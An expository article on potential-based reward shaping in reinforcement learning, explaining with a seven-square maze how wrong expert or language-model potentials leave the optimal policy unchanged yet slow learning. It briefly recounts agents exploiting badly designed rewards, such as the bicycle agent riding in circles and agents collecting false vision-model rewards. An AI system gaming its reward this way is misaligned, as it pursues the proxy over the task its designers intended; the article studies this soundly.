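# How incorrect expert knowledge slows reinforcement learning agents that rely on reward shaping

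## Reward shaping and what its guarantee leaves open

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. In many tasks the reward comes only at the end, and learning from it can take a long time. Engineers therefore often add extra rewards that encode an expert's beliefs about how to do the task, a practice called reward shaping. The expert may be wrong, but for one widely used form of shaping, a 1999 theorem guarantees that even badly wrong knowledge does not change the best solution to the task. The theorem does not guarantee how quickly the agent will find that solution. An agent with bad guidance may need far more training than an agent with none, and it may exhaust its training budget first.

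### Learning a maze from a single reward

A maze of seven squares is enough to show how this happens.

```
        Y
        |
        X
        |
    A - B - C - D - G
```

The agent starts at A and has to reach the goal, G. The side passage through X comes to a dead end at Y. Each square is a state, and in each state the agent has four actions: step north, south, east or west. Stepping into a wall leaves it in place. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one attempt at the task). Every other step gives 0. This task reward is called sparse because it is zero almost everywhere.

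Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, here 0.9, so the direct route, where the reward comes on the fourth step, has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. The value of a state is the return from that state under an optimal policy. The values here are 1 at D, 0.9 at C, 0.81 at B, and so on down to about 0.66 at Y.

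The agent has no map and none of these numbers. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and it corrects the estimate after every step. Q-learning, a classic method, uses the rule

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has entered, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. SARSA, an equally common method, differs only in replacing the maximum with the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next. Both methods usually choose actions by epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

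If all estimates start at zero, every correction leaves them at zero until the agent first reaches G, and its walk is random. Müller and Kudenko (2026) explain in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that all unsuccessful attempts have the same return, so nothing in them can guide the search. This hardly matters with seven squares, but the problem grows with distance. A random walker starting at the closed end of a straight corridor n steps long needs n² steps on average to reach the other end, which is 16 steps for a corridor of four and 10,000 for a corridor of a hundred.

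With α at 0.5, the first success raises only the estimate for stepping east from D, to 0.5. On the next direct walk, the estimate for stepping east from C rises to 0.225, and the estimate at A does not change until the fourth. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, describe a standard remedy for this slow spread, eligibility traces, which keep a record of recent steps so that one reward can correct many estimates at once. Traces spread a reward faster after the agent has found it, but they do not help the agent find it.

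### From a bonus to a potential

An expert who knows that the goal lies to the east could simply pay the agent for going that way. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into the problem with this. Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, and in their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to the passage of their paper that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces. Part of every lap headed towards the goal and earned a reward, and the rest of the lap cost nothing. (Retellings vary: in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) the bicycle circles the goal.)

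The same thing happens in the maze if each step closer to G earns a bonus of 0.5. An agent at D can enter G for a total of 1.5, or it can shuttle between D and C forever, collecting 0.5 on every second step, for a discounted total of about 2.37. The bonus has made shuttling the optimal policy, so more training would only make the agent shuttle more reliably.

The repair is to charge for the way back. The expert gives each state a number Φ(s), the potential, that rates how promising the state is, and the shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

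F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potentials can come from simple beliefs. In the grid-world tests of the 1999 theorem that Klassen presents, a move succeeded with probability 0.8, so the estimated number of steps left was the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and the potential was the negative of that estimate. For a harder grid, where the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, the potential also rose with each flag collected. In the plan-based shaping that Efthymiadis and colleagues describe, an expert supplies a high-level plan, and the potential is the number of the current step in the plan times a scaling factor.

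A perfect potential would equal the true value of every state. In the maze, the correct step at B (east, to C) would then earn 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while the step north to X would earn about −0.15. In every state, the right action would score zero once the goal reward is added, and every wrong action would score less, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would walk straight to the goal. Nobody has such a potential before the task is solved, but the closer the expert's potential is to the true values, the less the agent has to learn.

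### The policy invariance theorem

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential function. This property is called policy invariance. They also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any additive shaping reward that lacks this form may make a suboptimal policy look best.

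The first half takes a few lines to derive. Take an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and add up its discounted shaping rewards:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)], for t = 0 to T − 1

The step into s₁ adds γΦ(s₁), and the step out of s₁ subtracts γΦ(s₁). The same goes for s₂ and for every other state along the way. Two terms survive:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The discounted sum of the shaping rewards does not depend on the states visited between the first and the last. The term Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, which no action can change. If the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, the other term, γᵀΦ(s_T), goes to zero as T grows. Shaping then shifts every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

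The quality of the knowledge matters little here. For example, an expert might work from an outdated map that puts the exit at Y. A natural potential for each state is then 4 minus the number of steps to Y, except at G, where the episode ends and the potential is zero.

| Square | A | B | C | D | X | Y | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0 |
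| Old-map potential | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

On the direct route, the shaping rewards are 0.8, −1.1, −1 and 0, with a discounted sum of −1. On a detour that first runs up to Y and back, the eight shaping rewards, some positive and some negative, also have a discounted sum of −1, which is −Φ(A). The direct route therefore remains better by the same margin. Klassen's slides derive a stronger result from the equations for optimal values, that shaping lowers the true Q of every action in a state s by Φ(s). At B, the Q-values of all four actions drop by 2, so the gaps between them do not change. The same shift applies under every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

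When episodes end, the surviving term γᵀΦ(s_T) can change the optimal policy, because the agent's actions affect which state comes last. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two exits. The first gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10, while the second gives no reward and has potential 1000. Entering the second exit then adds 1000γ, compared with 100 + 10γ for the first, so the optimal policy changes for any γ above 10/99. The paper's solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, so that the shaping reward on the last step cancels what the earlier steps added. Removing only the final step's shaping reward does not work, because the potentials of the squares just before the exits could cause the same reversal.

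Grześ counts a time limit as an ending, which is the easiest case to overlook. If episodes in the maze stop after ten steps and the old-map potential still applies at the cut-off, an agent that walks to Y and waits there gets a shaped return of 0.9¹⁰ × 4 − 1, or about 0.39. The direct route to G gets 0.729 − 1, or about −0.27, so waiting in the dead end becomes optimal. If Y's potential is set to zero when an episode stops there, and only then, the return for waiting falls to −1 and the direct route is best again.

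The guarantee also requires the shaping reward to use the same γ as the agent's update rule. And if the potential changes during training, the number added on entering a state must be the same number subtracted on leaving it, a condition that Efthymiadis and colleagues take from earlier work by Devlin and Kudenko. This second condition is easy to break, and the formula in the preprint *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) does so. A language model scores each state against the current subgoal of a plan, and the score serves as the potential. A step that completes a subgoal adds the new state's score for the old subgoal, but the next step subtracts that state's score for the new subgoal. The two scores do not cancel, which leaves an extra reward for switching subgoals that the theorem does not cover.

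### An unchanged optimum and a slower search

With the old map, the step from B to the dead end X gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = +0.7, while the correct step to C, which leads out, gives −1.1. The step from A to B still gives +0.8, but at B and again at C the shaping rewards initially steer an untrained agent away from the optimal policy, which has not changed.

The theorem guarantees that shaping does not change which policies are optimal, but it does not limit how long an agent takes to find one. The convergence results for Q-learning do not set a limit either. Q-learning reaches the true values from any starting estimates if the learning rate falls in the right way and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but this is only guaranteed in the limit. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping with a fixed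 potential amounts to changing the starting estimates. Hounwanou and colleagues explicitly separate the question of which policy is optimal from how fast an agent learns it. They list the policies of a three-state task under four potentials, one of them 10 to 20 times as large as the task's rewards, and the same policy is best each time. No agent learned anything in that check, so it does not show how the potentials affect learning speed.

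"Slower" has at least three meanings in this literature. One is that the agent needs more steps or episodes to reach a set level of performance, such as reaching G in nine attempts out of ten. Another is a lower area under the learning curve (AUC), which is the average performance over all of training, so an agent that learns late has a lower AUC even if it ends up just as good. A third is higher regret, which is the total return the agent lost during training compared with an agent that acted optimally from the first step. All three must be measured with the task reward alone, because shaping can change the score of the same behavior. The direct route in the maze, for example, scores −0.27 with old-map shaping and 0.73 without it, although the agent performs equally well. In the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) likewise keeps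 the original objective as the standard for evaluating classical shaping.

A shaped agent is delayed if it reaches the optimal policy later than the unshaped baseline, which is the same agent trained on the task reward alone. In the bicycle example, shaping had changed the optimal policy itself, so more training would not have helped. An agent can also run out of training budget before it finds an optimum that shaping left unchanged, and its learning curve can look exactly like the one from the bicycle example. To tell the two cases apart, one has to check whether the extra reward term is a difference of potentials, whether the discount factors match, and whether the potential is zero wherever an episode stops. If all three conditions hold, the optimum is unchanged, and more training or better exploration could in principle reach it.

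Efthymiadis and colleagues report, from experiments that Grześ and Kudenko published in 2008, that agents with a flawed plan sometimes learned worse than agents with no knowledge, and in some cases failed to learn the optimal policy within a practical time limit. The guarantee applied to these agents, because they used potential-based shaping with terminal potentials of zero. Recent papers tend to describe the harm as small. Hounwanou and colleagues write that a poor potential "can only slow learning". Müller and Kudenko go further and expect inaccurate labels only to reduce the gain in speed. That would mean a shaped agent never does worse than the baseline, which the older results contradict.

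### Where the wrong knowledge comes from

Most wrong potentials start out as reasonable ones. Straight-line distance to the goal is a good rule of thumb in an open field but not in a building, where the square nearest the exit may be behind a wall. Maps go out of date, and plans can include steps that don't work. In the maze of rooms that Efthymiadis and colleagues used, the agent collects flags and carries them to an exit, and the plan may send it to a room for a flag that is not there. They remark that expert knowledge is often heuristic, so partial errors are to be expected.

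Language models now supply some of this knowledge, and their errors are harder to foresee. Hounwanou and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5 14B, a fairly small model from 2024, to plan 20 simple grid-world tasks. Its plans covered 54.8% of the subgoals in hand-written solutions, and an average of 5.3 out of 8 subgoals per plan matched nothing in those solutions. They matched subgoals by shared words, so some mismatches may only reflect different phrasing, and a current frontier model would probably do better. Müller and Kudenko have a small vision-language model compare pairs of images, then train a potential function on its preferences. They chose a small model to save money, accepting less accurate labels.

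How a model's errors affect learning depends on how its output enters the reward. In systems such as Text2Reward and Eureka, a language model writes the reward code directly, and Hounwanou and colleagues point out that this procedure does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), vision-language models sometimes rewarded agents for successes that had not happened, and the agents got stuck collecting these rewards near the start. Those rewards were not differences of potentials, and repeatable bonuses of that kind can also make a neural network's learning fail completely. If the same errors had been in a potential function, the optimal policy would not have changed, though the agent might still have spent a long time near the start before finding it.

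## How a wrong potential misleads the agent's value estimates

The old map doesn't change the best route through the maze, so any delay must come from the agent's estimates while it is still learning. Some agents keep these estimates in a table, with one entry for each pair of state and action. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that such an agent, when shaped by Φ, behaves exactly like an unshaped agent that starts with Φ(s) added to every estimate in state s.

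### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

Take two Q-learning agents with the same learning rate α and discount factor γ. The shaped agent receives the shaping rewards and has estimates Q. The raised agent receives only the task reward, but its estimates, written Q⁺, start out higher by the potential:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s)

As long as both agents go through the same steps, this equation stays true. The proof is by induction over updates. The equation holds at the start, because the raised agent's table begins that way. Suppose it still holds when both agents take action a in state s, receive the reward r and enter s′. Each agent now computes an error, the gap between the new evidence and its old estimate. The shaped agent's error is

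r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and the raised agent's error is

r + γ max Q⁺(s′, a′) − Q⁺(s, a)

We replace each Q⁺ with Q plus the potential. Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it comes out of the maximum as γΦ(s′), and −Q⁺(s, a) becomes −Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The two errors are then the same expression, so both agents change their estimate by the same amount, α times the error, and the equation still holds for the next update.

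The two agents also pick each action with the same probability. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the choice depends only on the differences between the estimates in a state, and adding Φ(s) to all of them does not change those differences. The same is true of purely greedy choice and of softmax exploration, which picks actions with higher estimates more often.

The result holds only if the agent stores its estimates in a table, the potential is fixed and depends only on the state, and the potential is zero at terminal states, where the agent with raised estimates has no estimate to raise. Wiewiora extends it to SARSA and to eligibility traces. It fails for an agent that picks actions in proportion to their estimates, since adding the same amount to every estimate changes the proportions. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) derives a version for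 agents with a critic, a separate component that estimates the value of each state. If the shaped agent's critic is lower than the unshaped agent's by exactly Φ in every state, their errors match. This holds exactly only if the training code handles time limits correctly and does not rescale the reward. The paper's code rescales the reward, and its critic is a neural network that has to learn the offset from experience.

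For a tabular agent, then, the shaping rewards at each step add no information beyond what is already in the starting estimates. Wiewiora suggests omitting them and using the potential to initialize the table.

The equivalence means that shaping doesn't change learning efficiency compared with an agent that already has the potential in its table. Compared with an unshaped agent that lacks the potential, shaping can make learning much faster or much slower. An appendix to *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) infers from the equivalence that shaping leaves learning efficiency unchanged, which is true only of the first comparison. The appendix also cites a more useful 2022 finding by Dann and colleagues that, under epsilon-greedy exploration, the speed of learning depends on how optimistic the starting estimates are compared with the potential.

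### How a false preference forms

The old map gives B a potential of 2. The raised agent therefore starts with an estimate of 2 for all four actions at B, and its first choice there is random. A potential rates squares and has no opinion about actions. The map's error enters the agent's preferences only after a step, when the update rule copies part of the next square's estimate back into the estimate for that step, which researchers call a backup. With α at 0.5, and all other estimates still at their starting values, a single try of each action gives these results:

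| Step from B | Next square | Its potential | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | X | 3 | 2.35 |
| East | C | 1 | 1.45 |
| West | A | 1 | 1.45 |
| South | B (wall) | 2 | 1.90 |

If the agent tries north first, that action's estimate rises to 2.35, above the 2 that the other actions still have, and from then on the agent steps east only by chance. If it tries east first, east's estimate drops to 1.45, so the agent tries the other actions and ends up going north. C has the same problem, because returning to B backs up a potential of 2, while continuing to D backs up 0.

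A false preference thus needs two neighbouring squares that the potential ranks in the wrong order. An error that both squares share largely cancels out. The absolute level still matters, though, because the agent also compares actions it has tried with actions it has not. The estimates for tried actions have started to move towards the truth, and the others still consist of the potential alone. (This is why adding a constant to the whole potential can change the speed of learning without changing any ranking.)

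Even with a perfect potential, learning depends on the agent's initial value estimates. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents crossed a 25-by-25 grid with the true values as their potential. Correct actions then have a shaped return of exactly zero. If all shaped estimates also start at zero, a correct action looks no better after the agent has tried it than the untried actions do, so the agent must try the wrong ones too before it can tell them apart. If the estimates start slightly below zero, a correct action's estimate rises above the rest the first time the agent takes it. If they start too low, the estimates of wrong actions rise as well. Starting slightly below zero therefore works best with a perfect potential, but it can do great harm when the potential is wrong.

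### The cost of overvaluing a dead end

Suppose a side room has a potential of 8, so the agent's estimate of its value starts at 8. Its true value is 0, because every visit ends the episode with a reward of 0. The estimate for the correct route is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit multiplies the room's estimate by 0.9. After 19 visits the estimate is 8 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 1.08, and only after the 20th does it fall below the estimate for the correct route, to about 0.97.

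The calculation assumes that the agent has only one action in the room. With four equally useless actions, each action's estimate starts at 8 and needs its own 20 visits, so the total is 80. The calculation also assumes that the estimate for the correct route stays at 1, and it ignores the small lag before the estimate for entering the room reflects the estimates inside it. A larger error adds relatively few visits. A potential of 16 takes 27 visits to overcome, and a potential of 80 takes 42.

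Inflated estimates take longer to correct at dead ends that do not end the episode. When the agent in the maze walks into a wall at Y, it stays at Y, so the update moves the estimate toward 0.9 times Y's own inflated estimate. With α at 0.5, each bump multiplies the estimate by 0.95, whereas ending the episode would halve it. Lowering the estimate from 4 to below 1 therefore takes 28 bumps instead of 3 episode endings, and Y has three walls, so it takes 84 bumps in total. Steps between X and Y also keep both estimates high, because each step updates one state's estimate using the other's inflated estimate.

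But the process does end. As long as a region gives no reward, each new piece of evidence from inside it is at most 0.9 times the highest estimate there, so the highest estimate cannot rise, and the agent keeps visiting the squares whose estimates need correcting. Wiewiora cites a 1996 analysis by Koenig and Simmons for the general case. When actions have predictable effects, an agent with optimistic starting estimates finds a goal in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. If the estimates start below the true values, the time can grow exponentially.

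### The cost of undervaluing the way through

Suppose the correct route is a corridor of three squares. The potential rates all three too low, and the greedy choice on each is to turn back. The agent has four actions, one forward, one back and two into the walls, and explores with ε = 0.1. It moves forward only if it takes a random action, with probability 0.1, and that action is forward, with probability 1/4, which gives a probability of 0.025 per square. The probability of moving forward three times in a row is 0.025³, or one in 64,000.

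This assumes that one step back ends the attempt and that the estimates do not change between attempts. The first assumption makes little difference. If the agent can also bump into a wall, or retreat a square and come forward again, its chance of getting through before it ends up back outside is about one in 52,000.

The second assumption is realistic if a lesser goal near the entrance gives a reward that keeps the estimate for turning back above the estimate for going on. Without that reward, the estimates outside the corridor come only from the potential and shrink with every visit. If the estimates inside the corridor are above zero, they will eventually exceed those outside, and the agent will go in.

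| Undervalued squares | Attempts per crossing, ε = 0.1 | Attempts per crossing, purely random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 16 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 64 |
| 5 | 102,400,000 | 1,024 |

The number of attempts grows exponentially with depth because the agent has to happen on the right move on every square in turn, and the probabilities multiply. Failed attempts don't improve later ones, since the evidence that would correct the estimates lies at the far end. The last column shows the same straight run for an agent that has no preferences yet. Compared with that agent, the wrongly guided one needs 1/ε, or ten, times as many attempts for one undervalued square, and each further square multiplies the gap by ten again. Raising ε to 0.3 shortens the wait for three squares to about 2,400 attempts, but the growth is still exponential, and the agent wastes more of its other steps.

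The first success does not fully solve the problem either, because without eligibility traces it corrects only the estimate for the final step. Even if that correction reversed the agent's preference on the last square, the next crossing would still need two lucky steps, a 1 in 1,600 chance.

Hounwanou and colleagues note that a bad potential can slow learning "arbitrarily" and, in the extreme, steer exploration away from the useful part of the state space. In the corridor example, three squares rated too low and a modest reward on the wrong side of them are enough to do this. The agent keeps visiting an overvalued room until experience corrects the estimate, but it avoids an undervalued corridor and so misses the experience that would correct that estimate.

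### Agents that explore through optimism

*Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes and Kudenko, 2009) describes how R-max, a model-based agent from 2002, explores through optimism. The agent starts with a model of the task in which every action in every state earns the highest possible reward. It always takes the action that looks best in this model, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent sometimes acts at random. When it has tried an action in some state m times, it replaces the optimistic entry with what it has observed and plans again. Its plan therefore either is already good or leads somewhere unknown, where the agent learns something. This is why R-max can guarantee that, with high probability, the number of steps on which it acts clearly worse than optimally stays below a polynomial in the size of the task.

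A potential can replace some of this blanket optimism with knowledge. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, redefined shaping for agents of this kind. According to Grzes and Kudenko, they proved that R-max keeps its guarantee if the potential never understates the value of a state:

Φ(s) ≥ max Q(s, a), with the maximum over all actions a

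Here Q stands for the true values. A potential that meets this condition is called admissible, a term from route planning. If the condition fails at some state, the agent may find a mediocre alternative that looks better and never go back. The epsilon-greedy agent in the corridor still has its one chance in 64,000, but R-max has none because it takes no random actions.

Engineers can get admissible potentials by leaving obstacles out of the model. Grzes and Kudenko compute theirs from a model in which no walls exist and every action has its intended effect. Such a model can only make the goal look nearer than it is, so its values are never too low. Leaving out details happens to have this effect in navigation tasks, but an outdated map that shows a wall across what is now an open passage can make the goal look farther away than it is. Grzes and Kudenko also let the agent correct the model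 as it learns, so a run of unlucky samples could push a value below the truth. To guard against this, their algorithm shifts the model back towards free space and plans again when the agent has learned nothing new for a set number of episodes.

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, calculated how much overvaluing actions can slow such agents. They give each agent an admissible estimate U(s, a) of every action's value and bound the number of steps on which its policy falls short of the optimum by more than a set tolerance. For R-max, the bound grows with the number of state-action pairs where U exceeds the state's true value minus the tolerance. For Delayed Q-learning, a model-free relative, it grows with the total excess of U over the true state values across all pairs. Lowering U from far too high to slightly too high everywhere therefore barely changes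 the R-max bound but greatly improves the Delayed Q-learning bound.

For these agents, even a poor admissible potential compares well with no knowledge. An agent that knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 must set U to 1/(1 − γ) everywhere, which is 10 for γ = 0.9. The old map's value of 4 at Y is closer to the truth. The comparison is less favorable for an epsilon-greedy agent, because without shaping its estimates start at zero and don't draw it to Y.

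Too much optimism still slows learning. RandomizedQ, another optimistic learner, starts with estimates twice the highest return the agent can collect, because the proof of its regret bound relies on them. *ReversedQ* (2026) proposes starting at the highest attainable return instead, and reports that this change alone had a large effect in tests on two tasks with 20 seeds each.

### Agents that rely on the potential for the long term

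Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion for a method they call HuRL. They point out that an ordinary agent with a perfect potential doesn't know that looking one step ahead is enough, and carries on learning about the distant future. HuRL therefore shortens the agent's view. It takes a guess h(s) at each state's value, which they call a heuristic, and a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, and gives the agent a modified task:

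- reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)
- discount factor: λγ

At λ = 0, the agent looks one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. At λ = 1, it faces the original task. Between these values, a wrong heuristic can change which policy is best, so the policy invariance theorem does not apply. HuRL therefore raises λ towards 1 as the agent gains experience.

They call the loss that comes from solving the modified task the bias, and they prove an upper limit on it. The limit is (1 − λ)γ times the sum of two totals:

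- the amount by which h understates the true values, added up along the path of the optimal policy
- the amount by which h overstates the best values in the modified task, added up along the path of the agent's own policy

Understating a state's value therefore does no harm if the optimal policy never visits that state, but overstating it does harm if the agent goes there at any point. Because the agent's path changes during learning, nobody can know in advance which states need checking for overstatement. The second total also discounts errors by γ, rather than the λγ used in the first, so it gives distant errors more weight.

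To get rid of the second total, Cheng and colleagues ask for a heuristic that is improvable, which means that in every state at least one action lives up to it:

max [r(s, a) + γ E h(s′)] ≥ h(s)

The maximum runs over all actions, and E is the average over the states that may follow. For any λ, an improvable heuristic never exceeds the best value in the modified task, which at λ = 1 is the true value. Lowering the whole heuristic by a constant can also make it improvable, but this only moves the loss into the first total. The value function of any policy, even a random one, is improvable because following the policy yields that value.

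The old map violates each of the two conditions on exactly one square. In the table, "best one-step return" is the left-hand side of Cheng and colleagues' condition, with the old-map potential used as h.

| Square | A | B | C | D | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Old-map potential | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Best one-step return | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
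| Never too low? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Improvable? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Admissibility fails at D, next to the real exit. If a second exit beside A gave a reward of 0.1, an R-max agent that stepped back from D before trying its east side could settle for that exit permanently. Improvability fails at Y, the exit that no longer exists. The squares on the way to Y satisfy improvability only because each has a neighbour with an even more inflated potential.

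The two conditions are opposed because the agents use the knowledge for different purposes. R-max uses the potential to encourage exploration and then replaces it with its own observations, so a value that is too high leads to some wasted visits. HuRL uses the heuristic in place of returns that the agent does not learn about, so while λ is below 1, more experience does not remove an overstated value from the agent's decisions. Cheng and colleagues stress that their pessimism is the opposite of admissibility, and only the exact true values satisfy both conditions. The epsilon-greedy Q-learner has neither guarantee, but it is closer to R-max because overvalued states are gradually corrected through visits, while undervalued ones may not be.

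Improvability alone does not make a heuristic good, as their example shows. In a chain of ten states, the optimal policy accepts a penalty on the right and passes up a small, nearby reward on the left. They tested two heuristics: the value function of a short-sighted policy and that of a random policy, which earns even less from the starting state. The random policy's values rise and fall along the chain like the true ones, and with them the agent reached the optimal return at a λ of 0.5 or less. With the short-sighted policy's values, the agent did not find the optimal policy at λ = 0.5 and succeeded only when λ was close to 1. Both heuristics are improvable because both are the values of real policies, so overstatement cannot explain the failure, which leaves the first total as the explanation. A short-sighted policy never collects what lies beyond the penalty, so its values are too low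 along the optimal route, like the potentials in the corridor.

### How sample complexity depends on the quality of the knowledge

None of these conditions says how much slower learning becomes as the knowledge gets gradually worse. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, tie the agent's regret to a single number for the quality of an approximate value function Ṽ. Their introduction describes a two-sided condition, Ṽ(s) ≤ V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s), where V\* is the true value. The formal assumption keeps only the upper half. There must be a finite β ≥ 1 such that, in every state and at every step of the episode,

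V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

Ṽ multiplied by β must be admissible. If Ṽ is half a state's true value, β must be at least 2. If Ṽ is zero at a state whose true value is positive, as with the old map at D, no β is large enough and the analysis does not apply.

The UCBVI-Shaped agent learns a model of the task and adds a bonus to the reward of actions it has seldom tried. It uses the approximate values Ṽ(s) to scale this bonus, so that it explores states of low supposed value less, and it caps its estimate for each state at βṼ(s). If an action's reward plus the cap for the state it leads to is below what the agent could get elsewhere, the agent soon stops taking that action. It also stops exploring states it can reach only through such actions. In a maze with the start in the middle, this could rule out the half that doesn't contain the goal.

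Leaving out logarithmic factors, the leading term of the regret bound after T episodes is

H β Ṽmax √(N A T)

H is the number of steps in an episode, Ṽmax is the highest approximate value, A is the number of actions, and N is the number of states that the ceilings fail to rule out. A further term covers the visits needed to rule out the other states. This term grows only with the logarithm of T, but with at least the square of β, and it is larger when the ruled-out actions are only slightly worse than the best.

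The leading term grows in proportion to β, and N may grow too, because higher ceilings exclude less. The comparable bound for the unshaped algorithm has H² where this one has HβṼmax. Once βṼmax exceeds H, the shaped agent loses its advantage in that factor, and if the ceilings also exclude nothing, its bound is worse than the unshaped agent's.

β is a peculiar measure of quality, however. If Ṽ is exactly half the true value everywhere, β = 2 restores the true values, and the bound is about as good as with perfect knowledge. Uneven errors do the damage, because the most undervalued state sets β for all the others. Suppose the potential in the maze were correct except at D, where it was 0.1 when it should have been 1. Then β would have to be 10, Y would get a ceiling of 6.6 in a maze where no return exceeds 1, and the agent could rule out nothing. Overvalued states, on the other hand, do not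 raise β at all. Their cost appears in Ṽmax and N.

The theorem also covers less than the title might suggest. UCBVI-Shaped does not add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, and it explores with bonuses, so the bound does not carry over to an epsilon-greedy agent with a potential. Because the bound is an upper bound, a larger value does not prove that the agent is slower. The theorem also assumes a finite table of states and a known reward function, and someone has to supply β. Gupta and colleagues suggest running several candidate values in parallel and using a selection method to favour the one with the highest returns, but this only helps if a valid β is among the candidates. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (Halconruy, 2025) addresses the assumption that a sufficiently accurate Ṽ exists before training, and proposes learning upper and lower limits on the values instead.

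Gupta and colleagues also tested the effect of β in small mazes with a single reward at the goal. They created the wrong knowledge by multiplying each state's true value by its own random factor. In the corridor mazes, β values of 1.2 and 1.5 made little difference, but very large values clearly slowed the agent down. The agent could tolerate much worse knowledge in an open grid because it could walk around a badly rated square instead of having to pass through it. Random errors don't consistently steer the agent in one direction, so these tests probably understate the harm from an outdated map, where the errors line up along a path and lead the agent to the wrong place.

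## How the step-by-step reward can mislead a neural-network agent

A table works for seven squares but not for a robot or a video game, so most practical agents store what they learn in neural networks. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common method for training them. A PPO agent combines a critic with a policy network, which gives each action a probability. After each batch of experience, the agent raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic predicted and lowers it for those that turned out worse. PPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it adjusts these probabilities directly.

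Shaping rewards cancel over a whole episode, but a PPO agent learns from single steps and from sums over short stretches of steps, where the cancellation is incomplete.

### From single steps to a policy update

For each step from s to s′, the agent computes an error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the critic's estimate of a state's value and r includes the shaping reward. It then judges the action by its advantage, a weighted sum of the errors on this step and the steps that follow:

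δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

Earlier researchers had proposed this formula, and *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) analyzed it more generally. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the agent looks before it relies on the critic. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weights halve about every 11 steps, so an error 50 steps later has less than 5% of the weight of an immediate one.

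At λ = 1 the agent uses the full discounted return, and Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that shaping then leaves the expected policy update unchanged. The shaping rewards after a state s add up to −Φ(s), whatever action the agent takes there. Shaping can still make the updates noisier. In single-step episodes, a positive potential adds noise if it is more than twice the reward of every action. They suggest that even the optimal value function, used as the potential, could add noise early in training, because the agent's returns are then far below it.

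At λ below 1, the update also depends on the critic. As Schulman and colleagues show, this biases the update only if the critic is inaccurate, but early in training it always is. Suppose the critic outputs zero for every state. Working through the sum, the shaping rewards contribute

−Φ(s₀) + γ(1 − λ) [Φ(s₁) + γλΦ(s₂) + (γλ)²Φ(s₃) + …]

The term −Φ(s₀) is again the same for every action. The rest is a weighted sum of the potentials of the states the agent visits next. At the common settings, the weights add up to about 0.83 in a long episode. The agent therefore gets credit for reaching states with high potential within the next few dozen steps, whether or not they lead to the goal. If the task reward is sparse, the agent has nothing else to learn from until it first reaches the goal.

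This influence fades as the critic learns. Once the critic's estimate for every state is exactly Φ lower than an unshaped agent's, the two agents' errors match, as noted in the discussion of starting estimates. If the critic cannot learn the potential accurately, some of the influence remains.

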